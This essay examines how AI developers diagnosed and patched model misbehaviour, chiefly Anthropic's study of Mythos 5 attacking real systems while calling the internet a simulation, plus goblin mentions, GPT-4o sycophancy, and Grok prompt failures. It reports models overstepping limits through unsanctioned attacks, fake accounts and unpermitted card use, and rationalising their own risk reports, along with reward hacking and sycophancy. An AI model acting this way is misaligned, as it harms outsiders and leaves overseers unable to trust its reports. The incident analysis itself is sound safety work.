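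OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words, and filtered out training data that contained them. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction against them to the Codex prompt. Since the habit appeared without the Nerdy prompt, it must have come from training. The direct test of the repair would be a model trained entirely after it, but OpenAI's account, published on 29 April, contains no results from one.

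Even with that gap, few explanations of a model's behaviour are this complete. OpenAI could count a particular word across a huge number of conversations and make a comparison that held the task fixed.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its July reading

Anthropic had none of these advantages with Mythos 5. It had one session of 1,881 actions and wanted to explain a long chain of decisions. In its July report, Anthropic's explanation was that the models had mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It based this on the most obvious source, the chain of thought, where the models had regularly called the internet a simulation.

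By 31 August Anthropic suspected misalignment, but left open how far the models had realised that the internet was real and whether they had knowingly ignored the signs. Its fuller study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), followed on 9 September. In it, Anthropic withdrew its July reading because that interpretation had relied only on what Claude said it believed. The company attributed the mistake to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly.

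When a model writes "this is a simulation", it may be stating the belief behind its action or making an excuse for it, and the sentence reads the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher has to find out whether the statement depends on the evidence and whether the action depends on the statement. Anthropic used four methods, and each has weaknesses.

### Reading the chain of thought

The simplest method is to read the model's reasoning alongside its actions. Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about action 30 and decided on the malicious package between actions 60 and 69. At action 81, when it found that PyPI's registration page had bot protection, it wrote that this smelled like the real internet. It rejected the idea one action later. After that, it usually treated evidence that the environment was real as evidence of a very thorough simulation. When security scanners installed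 its package, it took them for scripted actors.

Anthropic also found five places where the model saw evidence that the internet was real and responded by noting that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated. This looks like indifference, but the model wasn't considering a harmful action in any of the five, and an engineer choosing a tool might reasonably think the same thing.

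To find out whether the model could recognise the signs, Anthropic showed each tool output from the run, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether it was evidence of a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs real. In its chain of thought during the run, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real about 1% of the time (three cases), described it as part of the simulation 72% of the time, and ignored the question the other 27%. Three cases are about 1% of a total near 270, so the comparison seems to cover only part of the 1,881 actions.

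The two percentages measure slightly different things, because the copies had to answer a direct question, while the agent was busy with a task and didn't have to take a view. But even when it did, it chose "simulated" over "real" by more than 60 to 1.

A fairer objection is that the agent knew something its copies did not. Anthropic had told it that it had no internet access, and that was a good reason to start out sceptical. How long should such a starting assumption last? Suppose the agent began 99% sure that everything was simulated, and suppose each new sign was twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. By Bayes' rule, each sign doubles the odds that the internet is real, and after seven of them the odds are

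$$\frac{1}{99} \times 2^7 \approx 1.3,$$

which makes "real" the better bet. After ten signs the odds are about 10 to 1. The agent saw far more than ten.

The sum assumes that the signs are independent, but a sufficiently good replica of the internet would produce all of them at once. An agent that takes the possibility of such a replica seriously can explain away any amount of evidence, unless it looks for something a replica could not fake. Mythos 5 never tested its surroundings systematically. Anthropic's internal research model, which broke into a stranger's machine in a separate incident, did run tests and used about 50,000 tokens of reasoning on whether its surroundings were real, but still got the answer wrong. Its copies judged 66% of the evidence from that stretch real, while its own reasoning had labelled only 31% as real.

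Reading has one limit that no amount of care removes, which is that it cannot reveal a doubt the model never wrote down.

### Interrupting with questions

Anthropic's researchers also questioned the model. They cut the transcript off at a chosen point, inserted a message from a human, and collected the model's replies. The original agent never saw these messages, so the replies show what the model would have said if somebody had interrupted it there.

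The researchers asked the model at many points whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to uploading the package, it said they might in about 88% of its answers. The figure stayed around 60% until roughly action 170 and dropped to about 15% by action 250. It then fell close to zero and was still that low when the model published the package at about action 1,400.

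The share of answers admitting possible harm fell to near zero at a compaction, where a summary replaces the earlier part of a long session so that the text fits within what the model can read. The share jumped back to about 40% at the second compaction, around action 1,690. Although the internet was equally real throughout, the model's answers seem to have depended heavily on the account of events it was given, and a different summary could change them at once.

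Admissions of possible harm also rose, from 13% to 27%, when the researchers presented the question as a private note that the operators would not read. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model holds back such concerns when it talks to people, but calls the effect small. It does seem small, since nearly three-quarters of the private answers still admitted nothing. The promise of privacy may also have increased admissions by suggesting that there was something to confess. The model was slightly less likely to admit harm just after a dangerous action (13%) than after a harmless one (17%), but the difference is too small to be strong evidence.

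The most revealing exchanges were those in which the researchers asked a follow-up question. At action 81, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead given that chance, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered the figure to 1 or 2%. In 56% of such exchanges, the model took back its admission and insisted that there was no risk. It stopped or did less in only 7%. When the model changed its answer, it had received no new evidence, and the new answer allowed it to continue.

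This method's weakness is that the wording of a question affects the answer. "What's going on?" often got a different reply from "Are you connected to the real internet?" When the researchers told the internal research model that it had treated signs of simulation as decisive and explained away the other evidence, and asked whether this was biased, every reply agreed at least partly and 60% agreed fully. But the question already contained the accusation, and a model trained to be agreeable might have accepted it regardless of what it had been thinking. Agreeableness is a less likely explanation for Mythos 5's denials.

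Questioning the models did distinguish one incident from the others. Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission. When the researchers asked who had given permission, it admitted every time that its actions were not permitted. Its error was about permission. In later experiments, notices denying it access sharply reduced its attacks, while adding signs that the situation was real made no difference.

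### Resampling edited transcripts

The third method is resampling, which means running a model again from a chosen point in a transcript, often after editing the text before that point. It doesn't rely on the model's account of itself. If a piece of evidence caused an action, changing that evidence should change how often the action happens. Anthropic ran each version many times and used a language model to grade the results. When a rerun lasted several turns, another Claude model simulated the tool outputs.

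The researchers tested Mythos 5 at action 58, when it was only exploring what it could reach, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to the malicious package. At each point, they changed the tool outputs to make the network look more real or more fake, for instance by adding details from genuine or fake security certificates, and then let the model continue for five turns.

The edits changed what the model wrote but had no clear effect on whether it acted outside the sandbox. At action 67, the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real went from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%, whether the evidence pointed to a real system, a fake one or neither. At action 58, it acted outside the sandbox in between 74% and 89% of reruns, and this share didn't clearly depend on the evidence either. In one rerun, the model wrote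 that it was looking at the real package index, or a very complete simulation of it, and was proceeding regardless.

This is the strongest evidence against the July reading. If belief in the simulation had allowed the model to act, weakening that belief should have made it act less often.

Part of that reading can still be defended. "Might be real" is weaker than "is real", and a model could be sincere and still go ahead until it was nearly certain of doing harm. Another experiment supports this. Anthropic added one line to a tool output stating that the host was live, on the public internet, and not a replica. In these reruns the model never used its original route to upload the package, so it did not entirely ignore the evidence that the host was real, but in 22% of them it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

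A model that stops only when it is almost sure of harming someone is still reckless, and this model needed very strong evidence before it stopped. Only explicit evidence that the servers were not replicas was enough. Real servers don't usually come with such evidence, so the original run was very unlikely to include it.

The search for a simulated route is less worrying in one way, because the model was at least trying to avoid a real target. When researchers gave the internal research model only unambiguous evidence that its surroundings were real, it also never attacked them, but it always started looking for other targets that might be simulated. Anthropic is concerned that an agent that keeps looking will eventually mistake a real system for a simulated one. When the research model had a command for ending an impossible task and a promise of no penalty, it gave up every time within four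 turns of finding that its target was gone. Having no way to stop was therefore probably part of the reason this model kept looking.

Resampling can also show that a good outcome was lucky. In the original run, the research model recognised a real company and backed off. When Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from that moment, the model backed off in only 5.5% of reruns. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 200 actions about 68% of the time. If the same reasoning persisted across stretches instead, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

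The method is biased because each rerun starts from a transcript that already contains the model's earlier steps, so some of the bad behaviour may come from the model continuing them. Anthropic saw this with reminders about the scope of the task, which became much less effective after the model had taken a few turns, and it suspects that this "momentum effect" contributed to the biased reasoning. The model may also recognise that the tool outputs are invented. Because language models graded the results, Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage.

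### Looking for hidden doubts inside the network

A neural network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. Interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers represent. Anthropic used two tools to check whether Mythos 5's activations represented doubts that the model never wrote down.

A natural language autoencoder turns an activation into a paragraph of English that is supposed to describe what the activation encodes. The template lens is a cruder method. It averages the activations that come just before a given word, such as "perhaps", across a large body of text, then measures how closely the model's current activation resembles that average. A high score suggests that something like "perhaps" was active in the network, even if the model wrote something else.

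Both tools found hints that Mythos 5 had unwritten doubts about whether its environment was simulated. In sentences where the model described its surroundings as simulated, the template lens showed slightly raised signals for words of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in comparable text. In 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model had explicitly called the environment simulated, the autoencoder's descriptions contained a signal that it was real. In one case, the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page, while the autoencoder's description was of a real one.

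Anthropic rightly calls this evidence weak. An autoencoder can confabulate, fluently describing something that is not there. This transcript also contained many real web pages, and a description of a real page does not show that the model believed the page was real. The 19% would be more informative alongside the rate for sessions that were actually simulated. The template lens scores only one word at a time, and the measured gap is small.

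Anthropic also searched for rationalisation in the answers to its questions. Of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its surroundings simulated, 103 (about 4%) gave a stable signal, defined as one covering at least ten tokens in at least three of five runs of the autoencoder. Some of the resulting text described the model as building a justification for continuing. But the model was then writing an argument for why it could continue, so the tool may simply have been describing that argument.

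Anthropic trusts reading and questioning most, because researchers have the most experience with them. Both depend on the model being honest, which is in doubt. Resampling and interpretability don't depend on the model's honesty, but their results are more ambiguous. The case against the July interpretation therefore rests on several imperfect methods that support the same conclusion, and it would hold without the interpretability results.

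### Searching the training for a cause

To find out why Mythos 5 had come to reason as it did during the incident, Anthropic looked to its training and tried something like OpenAI's goblin search. It had language models look through training episodes for cases in which Mythos 5 recognised a rule and then justified not following it.

They found many mild cases. For Mythos 5, the rate was 3.4% of episodes early in reinforcement learning, 1.7% in the middle and 2.0% near the end. In the largest group, 42% of the flagged episodes, the model reasoned that the tests would not check what it was doing. The rate fell overall, but it should have risen, as it did with the goblins, if training had been rewarding this kind of reasoning.

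The behaviour closest to the incident was rarer, occurring in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes. In these, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and excused it by saying the website or program was not real. Most came from a set of tasks in which the model operates a computer through its screen. Some of the tasks had faults that made the intended solution impossible, and the model tried other things, such as guessing large numbers of passwords. In one task it used a colleague's credit card without clear permission, on the grounds that it was in a sandbox anyway.

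In those tasks the model was right, because the websites were fake. Anthropic suggests that a model trained mostly in simulations may come to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. This is plausible and would explain why Mythos 5 used the excuse so readily. But the rate of these excuses also fell during training, and nobody has shown that removing the faulty tasks would have prevented the incident. The falling rate doesn't fully rule out training as a cause either, because a model could learn a general lesson from a few early successes and apply it much later in a setting that looks nothing like the original task.

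Anthropic suspects two other causes. The first is reward hacking. Anthropic deliberately trained a test model on 80 real training environments that were open to cheating, and in simulations this model attacked outside systems in ways that the company's released models did not. This is evidence that faulty environments can produce such behaviour, but not that they did so in Mythos 5. The second is that the final version of Mythos 5 was trained without some early environments meant to teach models to accept failure and respect limits. Anthropic now calls this omission a mistake and thinks it probably contributed. Biased reasoning has since become less common in its newer models, but several parts of the training changed in the meantime.

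OpenAI could count a word and find the reward that favoured it. Biased reasoning is harder to trace because another model has to judge whether each episode contains it, and the mild form in training may not be the same thing as the severe form in the incident. Anthropic said it found no single root cause, which is probably the honest answer.

### A second Mythos 5 incident

The UK AI Security Institute's evaluation in late July provided a second case. The internet access was deliberate this time, so the misconfiguration behind the PyPI incident cannot explain what happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst of them, the model decided that a stranger's open-source project on GitHub was part of its target. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts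 to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

Anthropic replayed this transcript too, and Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) gives the main results. In replays that started before the attack, Mythos 5 launched it 83% of the time. This fell to 13% when the researchers edited the model's notes to warn that real people could be harmed. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, or 5% when it had explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic again attributes this to momentum, with the model's progress notes repeatedly reinforcing its belief that its approach was sound.

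Kumari also reports the 83% in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, but gives 0 to 13% as the range for three other models replayed from a similar point. Both 13% figures may be correct, or one of the two press accounts may have confused them.

The drop from 83% to 13% resembles a result from the internal research model. When Anthropic began that model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, the model backed off every time, compared with 5.5% of the time without it. In both experiments, the conclusion in the model's own words strongly affected what it did next. Biased reasoning is therefore dangerous in itself, because it can keep a model from writing the right conclusion and acting on it.

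The institute ran a separate study from Anthropic's, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation and observed what models did in it. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its reasons did not support that conclusion. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models produced similar results, though the problem was especially marked in Mythos 5.

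Järviniemi and colleagues argue that evaluators should still count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even though the people in a rebuilt evaluation really are simulated and the model could be said to have done nothing wrong. Their second finding is the better argument for this, because the simulation does not excuse a model that writes that real people would suffer and attacks anyway. The institute is independent of Anthropic but not of the incident, which happened in an evaluation it ran. Its agreement with Anthropic is still some evidence, because it used different transcripts and its own experiments.

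### METR's investigation

Nearly all the published analysis of the four earlier incidents comes from Anthropic, which built the models, chose the questions and used its own models to grade many of the answers. Anthropic has therefore signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. According to Anthropic, METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who are free to share confidential information. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, which the two sides can extend. If the eight weeks began on 9 September, when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended on 4 November.

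No findings from this investigation appear to have been published by early November. METR published two other pieces of work on Anthropic in that period, either of which could easily be mistaken for the result. The first was *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), published on 20 October. They describe it as relatively lightweight and based only on the company's internal Risk Report from August. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing. On 5 November, METR reported on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The Indian Express notes in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* that this work is separate from the investigation into the hacking incidents.

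Anthropic has released the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, so outsiders can check part of the case by reading the model's reasoning and questioning Anthropic's labels. To repeat the resampling, they would also need access to Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts to approved organisations. To repeat the interpretability work, they would need access to the model's activations.

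## Changing the system prompt after an incident

Developers seldom wait for a diagnosis as thorough as Anthropic's before they change something. They usually change the system prompt first, because new wording takes effect from the next session and needs no retraining. They can also limit a new line to one product, and if it makes things worse, they can remove it as quickly as they added it.

OpenAI relied on that speed in April 2025 with GPT-4o, a model that answers without a chain of thought. An update had made GPT-4o sycophantic in ChatGPT. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Staff changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of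 the model, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

The blogger and programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared the two wordings in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The old prompt included the instruction to "match the user's vibe". In the new one, OpenAI told the model to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee had said that the original system message had unintended effects, so the line about vibes appeared to be the cause of the sycophancy. OpenAI later said that it was not, and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround during the rollback. The company traced the problem to several changes in training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, these changes had weakened the reward that kept sycophancy in check.

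Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the prompt edit helped. The company published no measurement, and the rollback followed so closely that users couldn't have told the two effects apart. OpenAI may not have had a good measurement itself, because none of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy. That gap is partly why the update had passed review. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the few users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. It has since promised to let such problems block a launch. A company that has no test for a behaviour before launch will also struggle to judge whether an emergency edit two days later has worked.

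### Prompt edits that caused the trouble

xAI's chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X, went wrong twice in 2025 because of its instructions. On 14 May it began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about unrelated things. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. This was closer to misuse than to misaligned behaviour, since the bot followed its instructions and the fault lay with the person who wrote them.

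The person had bypassed xAI's existing review of prompt changes. xAI promised extra checks so that no employee could change the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub. It did not name the person or disclose the words they had added.

The second failure came less than two months later. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code upstream of the bot and accidentally restored instructions it had retired. The bot posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes without provocation. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation at length. The old instructions were live for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot at about 3 p.m. the next day. xAI says it noticed the bad replies that morning, so it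 took at least three hours to stop them, which is slow for a company that had promised a round-the-clock team in May.

xAI then ran ablations, which are tests that remove part of a prompt and check whether the behaviour changes. It blamed three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another instructed it to work out the tone of a post and reflect it, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. On xAI's account, these lines led the bot to put matching the thread ahead of its own values, so it echoed whatever extremist posts it found there. The company removed the retired code and restructured the system.

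Others had suspected a different edit. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI had added to its published prompt that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Willison first guessed that this line was the main cause, which was reasonable given the timing, but xAI didn't list it among the causes. xAI kept a version of the line for a while. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* found similar wording in the revised instructions, with a new condition that such claims must be supported by empirical evidence.

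Some people also doubted that any line of the system prompt was to blame. Willison, in *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who thought it credulous to blame the episode on a prompt, since small prompt changes don't turn other companies' models into Nazis. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, partly agreed. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* (2025) quotes his post of 12 July saying he had spent several hours on the system prompt but too much "garbage" was coming from the underlying model.

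Both explanations can be right. The ablations, if xAI did them well, show that the three lines triggered the behaviour, but not why a request to match the tone of a thread was enough to make a model praise Hitler. The answer to that must lie in training. Removing the lines was the right emergency measure, but it left the model just as easy to lead into similar behaviour.

Willison identifies the July model as Grok 3, which wrote out its reasoning before answering only when an optional mode was on. xAI did not say which model the bot was using in May. There is no sign that a chain of thought contributed to either failure.

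### Testing an edit and taking it back

xAI gave no figures from its ablations, and their results can mislead when lines interact. Suppose a bot's prompt contains two suspect lines, one about matching tone and one about being engaging, and suppose the bot echoes abusive posts at these invented rates:

| Lines in the prompt | If either line is enough | If it takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1% | 1% |
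| Tone only | 30% | 2% |
| Engaging only | 30% | 2% |
| Both | 35% | 30% |

In the middle column, removing one line at a time lowers the rate only from 35% to 30%, so each line looks almost harmless, although together they cause nearly all the misbehaviour. In the right-hand column, removing either line appears to fix the problem completely, so two engineers could each blame a different line. To be certain, a developer would have to test every combination, which takes 8 prompts for three lines but more than a million for twenty. In practice, developers remove lines one at a time or in groups and accept that they may miss something.

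Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes one such search in unusual detail. In April 2026 Anthropic was investigating complaints about Claude Code, its coding agent, which runs on reasoning models. The complaints were about poor work rather than misaligned behaviour, but the method is the same. The new Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write too much, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final response, unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested the line internally for several weeks, saw no drop in performance on the evaluations it ran, and released it with the model on 16 April.

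Users had already been complaining for over a month, because Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning and a bug had been deleting the agent's earlier reasoning on every turn in some sessions. These changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. While investigating, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, this time with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the length limits on 20 April, four days after adding them.

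A 3% drop is easy to miss. If it means three percentage points, imagine a test of 500 programming tasks in which the agent succeeds 70% of the time. Comparing two prompts on separate sets of tasks of that size gives a difference with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} \approx 0.029,$$

or 2.9 points, so a drop of three points could easily be chance. With 2,000 tasks for each prompt the standard error falls to about 1.4 points, and the drop begins to stand out. Using the same tasks for both prompts also helps, because a hard task is usually hard under either.

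A company can also mistake luck for a real effect, because testing many prompts on many evaluations will produce some drops of 3% by chance. Anthropic doesn't give the size of the evaluation, but it found the drop in two models, which makes luck less likely. Removing a line about brevity makes responses a little longer, so weak evidence that the line does harm is enough to justify removing it, though it would be a poor reason to retrain a model.

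Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It has built tools that make the changes easier to review, and it has promised a waiting period and a gradual release for any change that might make the agent less capable. It also wants instructions written for one model to reach only that model, because the length limits it wrote with the wordy Opus 4.7 in mind also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

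### Using a prompt to cover a habit from training

Sometimes the developer adds a line to the system prompt to suppress behaviour the model learned in training, even though nothing in the existing prompt caused it. xAI did this with Grok 4, a reasoning model whose reasoning users can't switch off. It released Grok 4 the day after it disabled the bot on X.

Users soon noticed that Grok 4 consulted Musk's opinions. When one user asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, and asked for a one-word answer, the model searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes similar searches on abortion and immigration, but none when users asked about the best kind of mango. Asking "who should one" support in the conflict, instead of "who do you" support, produced a longer answer that drew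 on a range of sources.

xAI had written nothing in the system prompt about following Musk. Its instructions for controversial topics called for sources from all sides. The company's explanation, which is close to Willison's, was that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, noted that it was Grok 4 made by xAI, and went to see what the company or Musk had said. The searches appeared in the log that users could see, so outsiders had spotted the pattern within about two days of the release. With the July bot, by contrast, the published prompt had pointed them to a line that xAI did not blame.

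On 13 July a note appeared in the published prompt that a fix to the underlying model was coming. Two days later xAI added a stopgap. Willison (2025) identifies the main new line as an instruction that responses "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of past Groks, Musk or xAI. BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reports that xAI also removed the permission to be politically incorrect and a description of Grok's dry sense of humour.

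xAI dealt with a second fault in the same batch of edits. Asked for its surname, Grok 4 had none to give, so it searched the web, found the jokes about the July incident and answered "MechaHitler". xAI had withdrawn the old instructions within a day, but it couldn't withdraw what people had written about the bot, and its next model was now reading that. The company added an instruction to distrust outside sources on questions about Grok's identity, behaviour or preferences, and to avoid searching in those cases. Later it appended the words "even when asked".

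xAI has not said how often either fault occurred before or after the edits. The three extra words are the best public clue, and they suggest that the first wording failed whenever a user simply told Grok to search. The rule has a cost as well. If someone asks Grok 4 why Grok praised Hitler in July, the model has to answer from its training, which may well have ended before the event.

OpenAI used a simpler patch for its models' habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added a line to what it calls the developer prompt in Codex, which runs on reasoning models. The line forbids any talk of "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless it is clearly relevant to the user's query. The named creatures match the ones OpenAI found overused in the model's training data.

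Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* found the goblin line twice in the instructions OpenAI had published with Codex. According to Slashdot, the instructions for earlier models in the same file don't contain it. OpenAI has not said how well the line works, but its post on the goblins includes a command that starts Codex without the goblin lines. Anyone with access to GPT-5.5 in Codex can run the same hundred tasks with and without them and count the mentions of goblins. None of the Grok edits came with a way to make this comparison.

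### Lines that outlive their reason

A system prompt line like the goblin ban should be temporary. If the next model doesn't tend to bring up goblins, the ban is useless and can do a little harm, for instance to someone writing a fantasy game. OpenAI keeps separate instructions for each model in the Codex file, so the line is easy to drop.

Anthropic has added a few such lines to its published prompts and later removed them. Breunig (2025), in *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions*, calls them hot-fixes, short instructions that address a known failing until the company has a more lasting fix. The prompt for Claude 3.7 contained several, including one for the trick question of how many times the letter R appears in "strawberry". The prompt for Claude 4 contained none of them, yet Claude 4 still answered the question correctly. Breunig concludes that Anthropic had almost certainly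 dealt with these failings in training. In April 2026, Willison noticed that Anthropic had also dropped a rule against writing out gestures and actions between asterisks from the prompt for Opus 4.7, presumably because the new model no longer needed it.

In practice, though, an old instruction can stay in a prompt because nobody decides to delete it. Many businesses write their own prompts for OpenAI's models and carry them over from one model to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* warns them against keeping every old instruction. Earlier models needed more detailed guidance, which can add noise or make answers mechanical with a newer model. OpenAI recommends saving words such as "always" and "never" for things that must hold every time, such as safety rules, and describing how the model should decide in other cases.

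OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that in a sample of the company's internal tests of coding agents, set-ups with leaner system prompts scored roughly 10–15% higher and used 41–66% fewer tokens. OpenAI calls the ranges directional. They cover several kinds of trimming at once, such as cutting repeated instructions and shortening tool descriptions, so they don't show how much harm an outdated line does by itself. The guide advises starting from a prompt that works, removing one group of instructions at a time and rerunning the same tests. It also recommends stating each rule once, because repeating a rule such as "ask first" can make the model seek approval for safe, routine steps. The goblin line appears twice, which goes against this advice.

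An old instruction that earlier models mostly ignored can also start to affect an agent's behaviour when the model changes. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that GPT-6 Astra follows instructions better than earlier models and is more sensitive to those it finds in files, including the notes that programmers leave in a project for their agents. Unclear or conflicting guidance in these files may make it stop work early, and OpenAI strongly recommends checking them.

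Trimming a prompt by test scores can remove rules that matter only in rare cases, a danger that OpenAI's guides don't discuss. A rule such as "ask before you delete anything" might matter in one session in 10,000. If a developer removes it and reruns a few hundred ordinary tasks, the scores won't fall and may even rise, because the agent no longer pauses to ask. The rule would seem unnecessary until an agent deleted something important. A developer can avoid this only by recording which incident each line was written for and testing the line on a similar case before removing it.

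### What a published prompt reveals

The prompt is the easiest part of a company's response for outsiders to check. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, compares system prompts to warning signs, which usually mean that somebody once did something foolish, and suggests reading them as lists of what the model used to do. Publishing the prompt gives users that list and lets them see when a company changes its mind, as with the words "even when asked". Igor Babuschkin, then at xAI, argued on principle, in a post he later deleted, that users should be able to see what the company is asking Grok to do.

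Companies publish the system prompts of some products but not others. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, notes that Anthropic publishes current and past prompts for its Claude apps but not for its agents Claude Code and Claude Cowork. OpenAI published the instructions for Codex, but Willison could compare the two GPT-4o prompts only because somebody had extracted them from the model. Even a business that writes its own prompt may not see everything the model is given. When Willison used GPT-5 through OpenAI's API, the model had the current date although he had not supplied it, which suggests that OpenAI was adding a hidden prompt.

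Publishing a prompt also does little good if the model receives a different one. In July 2025 Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts for the line about not being afraid to offend, the first of the three that xAI had blamed, and found that it had never been there. The blogger John Gruber (2025) pointed out that open prompts had been xAI's main argument for trusting it after the May incident, and that the company evidently did not publish all of them. Willison proposed that xAI update the public collection automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt. That would help, but the July instructions came in through a code change elsewhere in the system. To catch a case like that, xAI would have to publish the full text that its software assembles and sends to the model.

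Even a complete system prompt wouldn't show what each line does. Twice in 2025, readers compared a prompt with a model's bad behaviour and found a line that could plausibly have caused it. In GPT-4o's prompt it was the line about vibes, and in Grok's it was the line about politically incorrect claims. Both companies said the cause lay elsewhere, but neither published the measurements that could have settled the question. A prompt also doesn't show how the model was trained, which is where the GPT-4o problem began. The Decoder raised this limitation as an objection to xAI's openness.

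Anthropic's account of the length limits is probably the most useful disclosure about a prompt edit so far. It gives the exact line, the dates Anthropic added and removed it, and the size of the drop in one evaluation. The line came from the Claude Code prompt, which Anthropic doesn't publish.

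## How well written limits hold while an agent works

An agent may have to follow its instructions for a thousand actions or more while the session fills up with other text, whereas a chatbot's system prompt usually has to work for only a few exchanges. In Anthropic's four cyber incidents, the prompts set no limit on where the agents could look for the flag, and contained a false statement that there was no internet access.

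At the end of August 2026, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a list of practices that Anthropic also follows. Two of these practices concern how prompts are worded. Every prompt should state what is in and out of scope, including the targets, the permitted actions and the parts of the network to avoid. Evaluators should also write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), not as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access").

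### Why a false claim can mislead

Evaluators use the sentence "You do not have internet access" both to describe the sandbox and to keep the agent off the internet. If someone has misconfigured the sandbox to allow internet access, the sentence does neither. An agent that reaches a working website can then conclude either that the operator was wrong about the network or that the website is part of the exercise. Trusting the operator is normally a good habit, but here it leads the agent to the second conclusion, which is wrong and makes attacking the site look like part of the task.

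The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies when an agent finds an open connection, because it is a rule rather than a prediction that the agent could discover to be false. The instruction hints that a connection might exist, which could lead an agent to look for one, but all of these agents found one anyway.

Neither of Anthropic's two long posts about the incidents reports a test that changed only this wording, and the incidents only partly support the rule. Mythos 5 and the internal research model called the internet a simulation. But Claude Opus 4.7 received the same false claim and still recognised that its target was a real company. Anthropic found that the early version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated. In 87% of its reasoning passages, it treated the machines it was attacking as part of the exercise, and it did not question in any passage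 whether it had permission. For these two models, the missing scope seems to have mattered more than the false claim.

A prompt that followed the new rules might read: "Your target is the chat server at this address. You may scan it and try to break into it. Do not contact any other machine, even if you can reach it." The second sentence is useful because a short list of permitted actions is harder for a model to reinterpret than a list of forbidden ones. In Anthropic's simulated tests of biased reasoning, one argument for getting round an explicit prohibition was that publishing a package to a registry isn't really attacking the registry.

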